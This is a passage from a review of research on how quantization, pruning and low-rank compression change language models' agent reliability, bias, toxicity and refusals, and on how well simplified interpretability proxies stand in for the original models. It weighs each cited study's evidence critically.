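| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.069 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.201 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to +0.04) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.089 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.290 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
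| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

The mild Mistral build is the most worrying because it passes the perplexity test comfortably but still adds 1.73 wrong steps to a list of ten or eleven. Pruning raised Mistral's perplexity more but added no wrong steps. This contrast between the two methods appears in all three models, which makes it the paper's strongest result.

The evidence that bad builds pass the perplexity test is much weaker. The paper counts the low-rank Qwen build as passing, but at 1.17 it is above the limit of 1.15. The Llama build that clearly invented steps was at 1.29, so the test would have rejected it. Only one build in the table clearly passes on perplexity and fails on procedures, although the abstract describes the problem as occurring "across three model families". The second acceptance test, 513 MMLU questions, has a standard error of about 2 points,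 and the paper gives no MMLU scores for these builds.

"Invented" may also be the wrong word. The measure counts only steps that belong to other procedures in the collection, so it would miss a made-up step that matched none of them. One of those other procedures was in the prompt as a distraction, and the model may have copied steps from it. This would still be dangerous in a power station or a hospital, but it is a different fault from making steps up, and a developer could reduce it by supplying only one procedure at a time.

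The model also never carries out the steps it lists in the test, so the phrase "agentic execution" in the paper's title overstates what the test measures. Kennedy and Kennedy scored how many of the correct steps each build listed and whether it chose the right conditional step, but they report only the invented steps. A pruned model could leave out half the procedure and still get a perfect score on that measure if it invented nothing.

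In another experiment, the researchers chose how strongly to truncate each matrix in Qwen3-8B by measuring how much its outputs changed on random inputs. The resulting build predicted text better than one with randomly chosen truncation, but it still listed 0.64 more wrong steps per query than the original model (95% interval 0.17 to 1.23). This shows that improving a closeness score doesn't necessarily fix behaviour. It doesn't prove the researchers' stronger claim that closeness to the original doesn't guarantee safety, because a build can beat a random allocation without being close to the original.

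### A screen based only on the weights

Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the contrast to the shape of the compression error. Pruning scatters errors across a matrix, while low-rank truncation produces errors that line up. They propose that a build becomes unsafe when its error is both aligned enough and large enough. The quantization results give this some support, because moderate quantization caused no extra steps but sufficiently coarse rounding did (+0.10 per query, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.20).

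Their screen calculates two numbers, using the weights alone. Let Δ be the difference between an original matrix *W* and its compressed version, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the sizes of Δ's components, largest first. Adding up over all the matrices in the model,

$$\text{coherent fraction} = \frac{\sum_{W}\left(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_8^2\right)}{\sum_{W} \|\Delta\|^2}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\sum_{W} \|\Delta\|^2}{\sum_{W} \|W\|^2} .$$

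The screen flags a build only if its coherent fraction is above 0.007 and its error rate is above 0.01. The coherent fraction is the share of the error that lies in the eight largest components of each matrix, and the error rate is the size of the error relative to the weights.

| Build | Coherent fraction | Error rate | Flagged? | Invented steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, low-rank, mild | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | Yes | Yes |
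| Mistral, low-rank, stronger | 0.0079 | 0.0310 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, pruning | 0.0054 | 0.0319 | No | No |
| Llama, low-rank, mild | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | No | No |
| Llama, low-rank, stronger | 0.0090 | 0.0121 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, pruning | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | No | No |

All six results are correct, but Kennedy and Kennedy chose the thresholds using these same six builds, and six points are easy to sort with two adjustable thresholds. The six do not include the Qwen build that failed the procedure test. Kennedy and Kennedy call the thresholds illustrative and make the testable prediction that Mistral-7B should begin to invent steps once truncation cuts its size budget to 97.5% or less.

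The coherence threshold is unlikely to suit other models without adjustment. In an *n* by *n* matrix of pure random noise, the largest squared components are each about 4*n* times the variance of one entry, and the total is *n*² times that variance. The top eight therefore make up about 32/*n* of the total, which is 0.0078 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so scattered noise in a square matrix of that size would exceed the threshold. Wider matrices have lower values and contain most of the weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is probably why the pruned builds fall below the threshold. Because these two models have layers of the same dimensions, the fact that one threshold fits both is little evidence that it would fit others.

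The paper lists no affiliation for either author and covers only three models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters and none a mixture of experts. Still, its result for Mistral is large enough to justify a procedure test for any low-rank build that will work as an agent. The screen isn't yet reliable enough to replace that test.

### Compressed models as agents

*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed models on a wider range of agent tasks. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over several steps, often by calling other software. The paper's benchmark, ACBench, covers 15 models, most with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The models were quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, or pruned with methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda. Some tests check parts of the job, such as choosing a tool or breaking a task into steps. Others have the model act in a simulated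 environment, for example by running science experiments or playing text adventures.

At 4 bits, scores for using tools and planning workflows fell by 1% to 3%, while those in the simulated environments fell by 10% to 15%. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so small losses at each step can add up. Testing these skills separately would have missed most of the damage. The models lost more when they had to produce JSON, a strict data format that programs read, than when they could answer in plain text. This fits the GSM8K results under strict scoring.

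The size of the loss varied widely. On two planning tasks that need close reading, 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by up to half but did not lower Qwen2.5-32B's. In the simulated environments, only AWQ and Wanda kept the performance of 7-billion-parameter models acceptable. The 10% to 15% figure is rough because those environments contain just 270 tasks, and one has only 20. Dong and colleagues also used default compression settings. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, the 4-bit model did almost as well as its 16-bit version, so a large drop is not inevitable.

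Dong and colleagues also tested models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 43.6% on tool use, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, and its progress on a set of planning puzzles was 1%, compared with 33%. The two models are the same size, so the drop comes from the distillation training and not from making Qwen smaller. But the distilled model did better on traditional reasoning tests, which is a useful warning that high scores on those tests don't guarantee good tool use or planning.

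ACBench supports Kennedy and Kennedy's conclusion that a model can do well on quick tests but badly as an agent. It can't confirm their main finding, because it didn't test low-rank truncation. The two studies differ on pruning. ACBench found that pruning usually harmed tool use more than quantization did, while the pruned models in Kennedy and Kennedy's procedure test added almost no wrong steps. The simplest explanation is that the studies count different failures, since a pruned agent can fail a task by skipping a step or calling the wrong tool without adding a step from another procedure.

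## Whether a safety evaluation of the original covers the compressed model

Developers often run their safety tests on the original model, but many users use a compressed version. Suppose the original refuses 98% of requests for help with a crime. On one view, that result also holds for a faithful compressed version, because compression adds no new training data or aims. On the other view, every version is a new system that someone has to test in the form users receive.

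In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues for retesting models after compression. He writes that the field treats compression as "a nonevent for safety" and that an evaluation is valid only for the exact version tested. He doesn't oppose quantization, but he wants evaluations to record the model's precision and configuration and to include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

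He names no developer or regulator who claims outright that a compressed model inherits the original's safety evaluation. The closest published statement is in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which advises developers to start from a trustworthy original because its quantized versions will be about as trustworthy. *Decoding Compressed Trust* also calls for a full evaluation of heavily compressed models that rely on a random calibration sample, so it doesn't assume that every compressed version is as trustworthy as the original.

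### The evidence from 2024

Hong and colleagues compressed three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They scored each build from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness.

| Compression | Result |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | Under 3 points lost on every dimension |
| 4-bit quantization of Llama 2 Chat | Under 5 points lost on every dimension, with gains in fairness and ethics |
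| 3-bit quantization of Llama 2 Chat | Large losses on several dimensions, over 50 points in the worst case |
| Half the weights pruned, in a 2:4 pattern | Over 5 points lost on at least three dimensions |

One 3-bit model made with AWQ still scored well on the MMLU exam, so a developer who relied on exam scores would have missed its losses elsewhere.

The study is weaker evidence about refusals. Hong and colleagues count any answer outside the expected set as a refusal, even if the model didn't understand the question. Their privacy test treats such an answer as safe because it leaks nothing, so a damaged model can improve its privacy score by giving useless answers. They report refusal rates alongside the scores to expose this problem, but the rates don't measure how often a model declines a dangerous request.

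In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast between quantization and pruning. They made 35 compressed versions of each of four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter sizes of Llama 2 and of Tülu 2, which is Llama 2 with extra training to follow instructions. Quantization mostly preserved levels of toxicity and stereotyping, while pruned models differed substantially from their originals once about 40% of the weights had been removed. The table shows some results for a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2. MT-Bench grades conversation out of 10, TruthfulQA tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, and the last column gives the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to provoke hate speech.

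| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.93 | 48.8% | 57.7% | 0.10% |
| 8-bit (LLM.int8()) | 5.81 | 46.7% | 57.8% | 0.08% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 5.68 | 41.5% | 56.3% | 0.07% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 3.43 | 43.9% | 55.3% | 0.08% |
| Half pruned with Wanda | 3.86 | 36.7% | 41.9% | 0.05% |
| Half pruned, smallest weights first | 2.68 | 31.1% | 30.5% | 0.27% |

The model pruned with Wanda has the lowest toxicity in the table, although it lost a third of its conversation score and over a quarter of its truthful answers. In a more extreme case, pruning the smallest weights of Llama-2-13B drove toxicity close to zero because the output was no longer language. The 4-bit AWQ build kept its truthfulness and low toxicity but lost more than 40% of its conversation score. AWQ usually does much better, so the build may have had some other fault, which neither safety score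 would have revealed.

"Mostly preserved" describes averages, and shifts for different groups can cancel out in an average, as on WinoBias. In Llama-2-13B, measured age bias rose by 9.4 points with 8-bit rounding and by 10.6 points with AWQ.

The order of pruning and instruction training also matters. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama 2 before training it to follow instructions, the model wrote less toxic text than one pruned afterwards, but generally made more stereotyped choices. A developer who prunes first therefore can't assume that tests of the unpruned instruction-following model apply to the pruned one.

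More recent work also favours quantization for small models. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits scored about 63% for trustworthiness, well above the smaller uncompressed models it might replace. Like the earlier equal-memory comparisons, this result supports choosing the 4-bit build but doesn't justify skipping its safety tests.

### When a safer score means a weaker model

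Lost ability can also look like safety in reasoning models. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three of them with H-CoT and Mousetrap, two collections of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals). Compressed versions that reasoned better tended to give more harmful answers. The paper concludes that the apparent safety gains came mainly from weaker reasoning. Some models tried to comply but failed to produce a usable harmful answer.

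An evaluator should count those failed attempts separately from refusals. The user gets nothing dangerous in either case, but a failed attempt shows that the safeguard did not work, so a more persistent user, or one with better tools, might succeed.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) also found that toxicity often fell. They tested four models in seven quantized forms. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-14B second. The stereotype score, where lower is better, comes from BBQ questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people stole something. The toxicity test asked the models to write toxic text about particular groups.

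| Version | MMLU accuracy | Stereotype score | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% / 79.7% | 3.8 / 2.2 | 88.9% / 56.5% |
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 62.9% / 79.9% | 5.9 / 2.0 | 89.4% / 57.8% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 65.9% / 79.9% | 5.3 / 2.2 | 87.1% / 30.2% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 64.8% / 78.7% | 7.0 / 1.6 | 76.6% / 50.4% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 58.5% / 79.2% | 6.3 / 3.0 | 87.0% / 25.6% |
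| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 42.6% / 74.6% | 13.0 / 2.2 | 52.4% / 19.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 47.5% / 75.1% | 2.3 / 2.3 | 24.8% / 24.7% |

Lost ability may explain some of the falls in toxicity, since several of the largest came with large losses on MMLU. It can't explain all of them, because the 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Qwen kept its MMLU score while its toxicity fell by 26 points. That change is welcome, but it means the original's toxicity figure doesn't describe the build. Marcuzzi and colleagues removed refusals and empty answers before scoring, so these results don't show whether quantization changed how often the models refused to write toxic text.

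### Stereotypes at lower precision

The stereotype scores in the table are evidence against a general rule that 8-bit builds behave like the original in every respect. Llama's score rose by a statistically significant 1.5 to 2.1 points in each of its three 8-bit builds (the third, made with AWQ, scored 5.7), and it more than tripled at 3 bits. Qwen's score hardly changed at any precision, so a rule based on Qwen would have been wrong for Llama.

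Other tests by Marcuzzi and colleagues are less informative. In one, a model predicts people's incomes, and the team compares the share of positive predictions for men and women. Llama's gap was 6.1 points before compression, 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ and 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ. It is hard to believe that 8-bit rounding would widen the gap when 4-bit rounding, which is harsher, nearly closed it. Chance probably accounts for much of this, since the team ran the test only once, on 200 prompts.

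When Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compression appeared to reduce bias. On RedditBias, for example, Llama preferred the stereotypical sentence 73.4% of the time before compression and 66.7% after 3-bit AWQ. The compressed models gave both kinds of sentence a lower probability, which the team interprets as growing uncertainty. A developer could therefore report more or less bias for the same compressed model, depending on the test.

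In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal used the same kind of unanswerable BBQ question to look for new stereotypes in answers to individual questions. They asked three models 12,148 questions, five times each, at five levels of precision. The correct answer was always "unknown". The table covers only questions for which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype. It shows how often the compressed model chose it at least once, alongside the increase in perplexity.

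| Model | New stereotypes, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Random variation between runs could produce some of these changes, but probably few, because the 8-bit figures are all below 1%. The changes at 3 bits also went mostly toward the stereotype. Phi chose the stereotype in 19.5% of its answers to the previously unbiased questions, and 21.1% of those questions changed, so it chose the stereotype on about nine in ten of the questions that changed. The same calculation gives similar results for the other two models.

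Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from their early training. Their averages fit a simpler explanation, that the models guessed more often. As precision fell from 16 to 3 bits, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% and stereotypical answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. Answers naming the other group must therefore have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Both kinds of answer grew by about the same amount, and the stereotype's share of answers that named a group fell from 74% to 66%. The people those guesses are about are still worse off than when the model answered "unknown".

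The overall effect was small. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, averaged 0.18 between the 16-bit and 3-bit versions, and values below about 0.2 usually count as negligible. The paper reports an average of 0.74 for questions on which the original already chose the stereotype at least once, and treats this as amplified bias. But it also reports that stereotypical answers to already biased questions fell from 95.8% to 70.6%. That fall gives an *h* of about 0.73, so the larger effect is probably mostly a reduction in bias.

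The paper is right that perplexity can miss these changes, but its abstract understates how much perplexity rose at 4 bits, giving under 3% for all three models when the measured increases range from 2.8% to 10.5%. Mistral is the convincing example, because at 3 bits it would pass a test that allowed perplexity to rise by 15%, even though it gave new stereotypical answers to more than a sixth of the questions it had previously handled well. Qwen would fail the same test, with only a third as many new stereotypical answers.

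### Open-ended answers and the missing baseline

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the study behind Ferrara's article, examined whether short safety tests miss stereotypes that a model produces unprompted in longer answers. It used 320 open-ended requests in eight languages. In one example of this kind of prompt, a landlord asks about tenants who are behind on the rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The main experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, and the columns show the measured bits per weight.

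| Test | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused directly harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Chose the unbiased answer on BBQ | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| MMLU-Redux accuracy | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotypes in open answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

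The first row is good evidence that the original's safety results carry over to the compressed version, at least for this model and for plainly harmful requests. Refusals barely changed even at about one bit per weight, where the exam score dropped by 7 points.

Ferrara describes increased bias as the main side effect of quantization, but he did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model. That model may also have put stereotypes in a quarter of its answers, in which case compression did not cause them. His smaller tests on five other model families suggest that much of the problem existed before compression. Claude found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of answers in every family, with no clear difference between 8-bit and 2-bit builds. Since 8-bit builds usually behave much like their originals, the originals would probably have scored about the same. But with only 60 answers per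 build, the comparison could easily miss a moderate increase.

The table supports Ferrara's call for open-ended tests more strongly than his call to retest every build, because short tests would also have missed these stereotypes in the original model, if it produced them.

Whether the problem grows with compression depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the model under test, flagged nearly twice as many answers at 1.1 bits as at 5.2. Claude's figure rose by 3 points and then levelled off. In a pilot, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85% of items, while Qwen3-8B's ratings did not correlate with either of theirs, so Claude's flatter trend deserves more weight. An independent judge reviewed 48 answers that Qwen3-8B had flagged at the lowest precision and found no biased content in 10 of them. Ferrara calls the increase provisional.

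His second set of open-ended prompts, CEB, gives better evidence of harm from compression. With about 960 answers at each precision, the independent judge found biased text in 13.5% at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. The difference is more than five standard errors, and Qwen3-8B also found a rise. There is still no 16-bit score, but a change this large between two builds of the same model is hard to dismiss. The rate reached 37.6% at the lowest precision, but that model was built separately, so precision may not be the only cause.

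The reasoning setting can matter as much as precision. Reasoning before answering cut Qwen3.6-27B's rate of stereotypes roughly in half on the first set of prompts, but made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B. Both results rely on the weaker judge, but they are a reason to test a build with reasoning on and off if users can choose.

### Why refusals might survive when other behaviour changes

Ferrara's explanation applies the point about near-ties to whole behaviours: rounding changes the narrowest preferences first. Let *m* be the model's margin in favour of the safe response, and σ the typical size of the disturbance that rounding causes. If the disturbance is normally distributed, the chance that the model switches to the unsafe response is

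$$\Pr(\text{switch}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Removing one bit doubles σ along with the rounding error.

Suppose σ is 1 at 4 bits and 4 at 2 bits. A refusal with a margin of 8 almost never switches at 4 bits and switches about 2% of the time at 2 bits. A safe response with a margin of 1 switches 16% of the time at 4 bits and 40% at 2 bits. Developers train models directly to refuse dangerous requests, which probably creates wide margins, but they rarely train models not to produce unprompted stereotypes in long answers.

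This explanation is plausible, but Ferrara did not measure the margins, and the formula holds only if the disturbances are small enough for the margin to change linearly, which is doubtful at 1 or 2 bits. If it is right, a compressed model should stop refusing borderline harmful requests before blatant ones. Tests that use only blatant requests would then overstate the model's safety.

The account may also explain why BBQ results differ between studies. The older, smaller models that Rath and Maliakkal tested often stopped answering "unknown" at 3 bits, while Qwen3.6-27B still answered "unknown" almost every time at 1.1 bits. The newer model may have wider margins on these questions. Ferrara suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the model saw similar questions in training and recognises the format. Either way, a steady BBQ score is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

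### What an evaluation record has to identify

The disagreement matters for regulation because, according to Ferrara, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly depend on documented model evaluations. He argues that a certificate that doesn't state the precision may describe a different model from the one people use. He cites no provision in either law that allows or forbids applying the original's evaluation result to a compressed version. He is arguing for what such rules should require, and his article doesn't establish how they currently treat compressed versions.

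A nominal precision such as "4-bit" wouldn't be enough, because some parts often stay at higher precision, as in NVIDIA's builds. The "4-bit" Qwen build in *QuantiBias* averages 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" build averages 2.8. The study's labels make builds sound 11% to 40% smaller than they are. Ferrara's article wrongly claims that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Those factors match how much smaller the builds are than the 16-bit model, since 16/5.2 is about 3 and 16/1.1 is about 14.

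Ferrara points out that even two copies of a model with identical bytes can calculate at different precision, depending on the software that serves them. Two companies hosting the same open model could therefore give users somewhat different behaviour. Ferrara recorded the software for each run but did not vary the precision of the activations, so the study doesn't show how large these differences are. Until someone measures them, a test on one host is only indirect evidence about another.

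Many services also use a separate guard model to check prompts and answers for unsafe content, and developers compress these models too. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard model that its developers pruned, distilled and quantized to run on devices such as phones, "without sacrificing safety" by their account. If a safety evaluation used the full-size guard, its result doesn't automatically cover a phone app that uses the small one, even if the chat model is the same.

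## Simplified models used to explain larger ones

Researchers also simplify models to understand them. A language model's activations can have thousands of dimensions, so a researcher may keep only the few directions along which they vary most, or sort them into a handful of clusters. The complexity score is then the number of dimensions, clusters or features, and researchers usually accept the simplified model if it agrees with the original on familiar inputs. Nobody deploys the simplified model, so if it behaves differently from the original on other inputs, the harm is a false belief about a model that people are still using.

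### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that agrees with the original on familiar inputs also agrees with it on unfamiliar ones. They trained a small language model on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They tested it on predicting closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The model appears to use its first layer to work out how deeply nested each position is, and its second to find the latest open bracket at the right depth.

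The second layer finds it through attention. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and the better a query matches an earlier key, the more weight that earlier position gets. The team simplified this layer in three ways:

- Truncation keeps only the parts of the queries and keys that lie along the strongest few directions in 1,000 training strings. This is low-rank truncation applied to activations instead of weights.
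- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. It doesn't depend on any sample of data.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Truncated to 4 dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% agreement | Close agreement |
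| New pattern | Nearly perfect | Clear disagreement | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Clear disagreement | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering and truncation gave similar results. A researcher who checked only the familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explain the model almost completely.

However, the test on familiar patterns was unusually easy. Long patterns rarely repeat, so the test used only short strings, of at most 30 tokens. When the team drew strings at random from the same source as the training data, nearly all of them had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. An ordinary random sample would therefore have revealed much of the problem, and only the depth test needed inputs unlike the training data.

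### Why a simplified model can do worse or better

Write *q* for a query, *k* for a key and *V* for the matrix whose columns are the directions that truncation keeps. The original's matching score is *q*ᵀ*k*, and the simplified model's is

$$q^\top V V^\top k \;=\; q^\top k \;-\; q^\top (I - VV^\top)\,k .$$

The last term is the contribution of the discarded directions. Truncation ranks directions by how much the training strings vary along them, so it can discard one that matters only for rare or difficult strings. Suppose the right bracket scores 5.0, a wrong one scores 4.6, and a discarded direction supplied 0.6 of the right bracket's score. Truncation lowers the right bracket's score to 4.4, below the wrong one's. In a short string where no wrong bracket scores close to the right one, the same reduction would not change which bracket scores highest.

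Friedman and colleagues found that their simplified models preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred its exact value, so they often picked a bracket two levels away from the right one. With eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

A researcher who treated the original's attention as one-hot would have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the original on deeply nested strings, even though this simplification had matched it on new patterns. In those strings, the original tended to spread too much weight over other positions, even when it gave the most to the right bracket. Suppose it gives 40% of its weight to the right bracket and 20% to each of three brackets of another type. The other type has more weight in total, so the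 original may predict the wrong type. One-hot attention gives all the weight to the right bracket, which removes the error.

### From brackets to computer code

The team then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions. Each model had 16 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights). They truncated one head at a time and compared each simplified model with its original on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

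Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages, but nesting depth made no visible difference, perhaps because the surrounding text in code that people write often gives other clues to the next bracket. The drop was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. The worst case was a head that helps the model copy earlier words. Truncating it from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in the other languages.

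The team also tried a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Agreement held up when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and fell slightly on longer sequences. These gaps are therefore common but not universal, and it is hard to predict which kind of unfamiliar input will cause one. All the models were small, and the team simplified one component at a time. Explaining a whole model usually means simplifying many components together, which could widen the gaps.

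### Features after quantization

Explanations made for an original model may also fail on its compressed versions. Many current explanations rely on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. People can interpret many of these features. One might be active on text about tax, for example.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether these features survive rounding. Duan ran each original model and its builds on the same Wikipedia text, passed all the activations through the same unchanged autoencoder, and correlated each feature's activity in the original with its activity in the build. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

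| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved, but nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. At 6 bits, its perplexity rose by only 4%, but about half of its features fell below the threshold. Most of the affected features were degraded rather than lost, since none of Gemma's had a correlation below 0.5 at 6 bits.

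The perplexity figures for Gemma are the weakest part of the evidence. The original model scored 458 in the main test, far worse than the 68 of Pythia-70M, which is about 30 times smaller. More context lowered Gemma's perplexity only to 46. Something in the set-up probably kept it from predicting text normally, and a small disturbance could easily improve a model that is running badly. Pythia gives cleaner but milder evidence. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by 2.3%, and 14% of its features did not survive. At 6 bits, its perplexity rose by 15%, which many acceptance tests would catch.

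The survival rates also depend on where and how Duan measured them. The Pythia figures come from layer 4, but in layer 2 of the same 6-bit build, 99.95% of features survived, perhaps because rounding errors had passed through fewer layers. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises the layer 4 figure from 62% to 80%. Duan also used simple rounding with one scale for each output of a layer, so methods such as GPTQ and AWQ may well preserve more features at 4 bits.

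For comparison, Duan pruned the smallest weights of each original model until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit build. This removed about 17% of the weights. In Pythia, 61% of features survived pruning, almost the same as under rounding. In Gemma, only 39% did, although the pruned model's perplexity was slightly higher.

The two methods affected mostly the same features. In Gemma, rounding affected 49% of features and pruning affected 61%. Of the features affected by either method, 79% were affected by both. That is about the highest overlap possible given those percentages, so pruning affected nearly every feature that rounding did. Features that never became very active in the original were the most vulnerable. When Gemma's features were ranked by peak activity, only 5% of the lowest quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the highest quarter.

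### Reusing an explanation on a build

Work on pruning seems to give more reason to reuse old explanations. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda for *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. At one location in the model, an autoencoder trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, while one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) also recommends keeping existing autoencoders after moderate pruning with Wanda.

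However, one of their own results shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well in a model that no longer works. After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the variance that the original model's autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, but the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text.

These pruning results and Duan's can both be true, because an old set of features may still describe a build's activations while individual features become active on different words. A company that uses a feature to detect when its chatbot discusses self-harm needs that feature to respond to the same conversations in the build, and low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee this. The company should rerun the autoencoder on the build with labelled conversations and, if necessary, reset the activity level that triggers an alert.

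If the explanation also claims that a feature causes some behaviour, someone has to change the feature in the build and check whether the behaviour changes. Correlations can't replace this test. Borobia and colleagues found that the features best preserved by pruning affected the output no more than the worst preserved ones. Duan ran no such tests, so his results don't show how much the blurring would matter in practice.

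Compression can also change the explanations of an image classifier's decisions. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) used LIME, which estimates how much each part of a picture influenced the classification. The correlation between explanations for the 4-bit version and the original was 0.98 for DenseNet-161 but 0.28 for MobileNet-V2.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools can mislead researchers about a model even when nobody has compressed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. Researchers build a more interpretable proxy and check that it reproduces the original's outputs or activations. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the proxy may contain features and circuits (connected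 parts that together do a job) that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the proxy, they can't conclude that the original has none.

Published work sometimes makes this inference. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one kind of circuit was absent from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper concludes that a faulty proxy doesn't explain the absence, because the proxy's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. By the survey's argument, matching outputs can't rule out a faulty proxy.

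Barez and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to test proxies with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run of a model into another. With the bracket model, a researcher could take the signal for depth 3 from one string and insert it into a string where the depth is 5, in both the original and the proxy. If the proxy has the right mechanism, both should then match a bracket at depth 3. The second remedy is to train proxies to pass such tests. Passing them is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, but the tests cover only the values and inputs that someone thinks to swap.

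*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a related check that replaces some of the original's layers with the proxy's and measures how much the output changes. When the researchers removed one part of the proxy's training, its activations stayed close to the original's, but the mixed model's output differed from the original's much more than before. Similar activations are therefore not enough to show that a proxy's layers can replace the original's.

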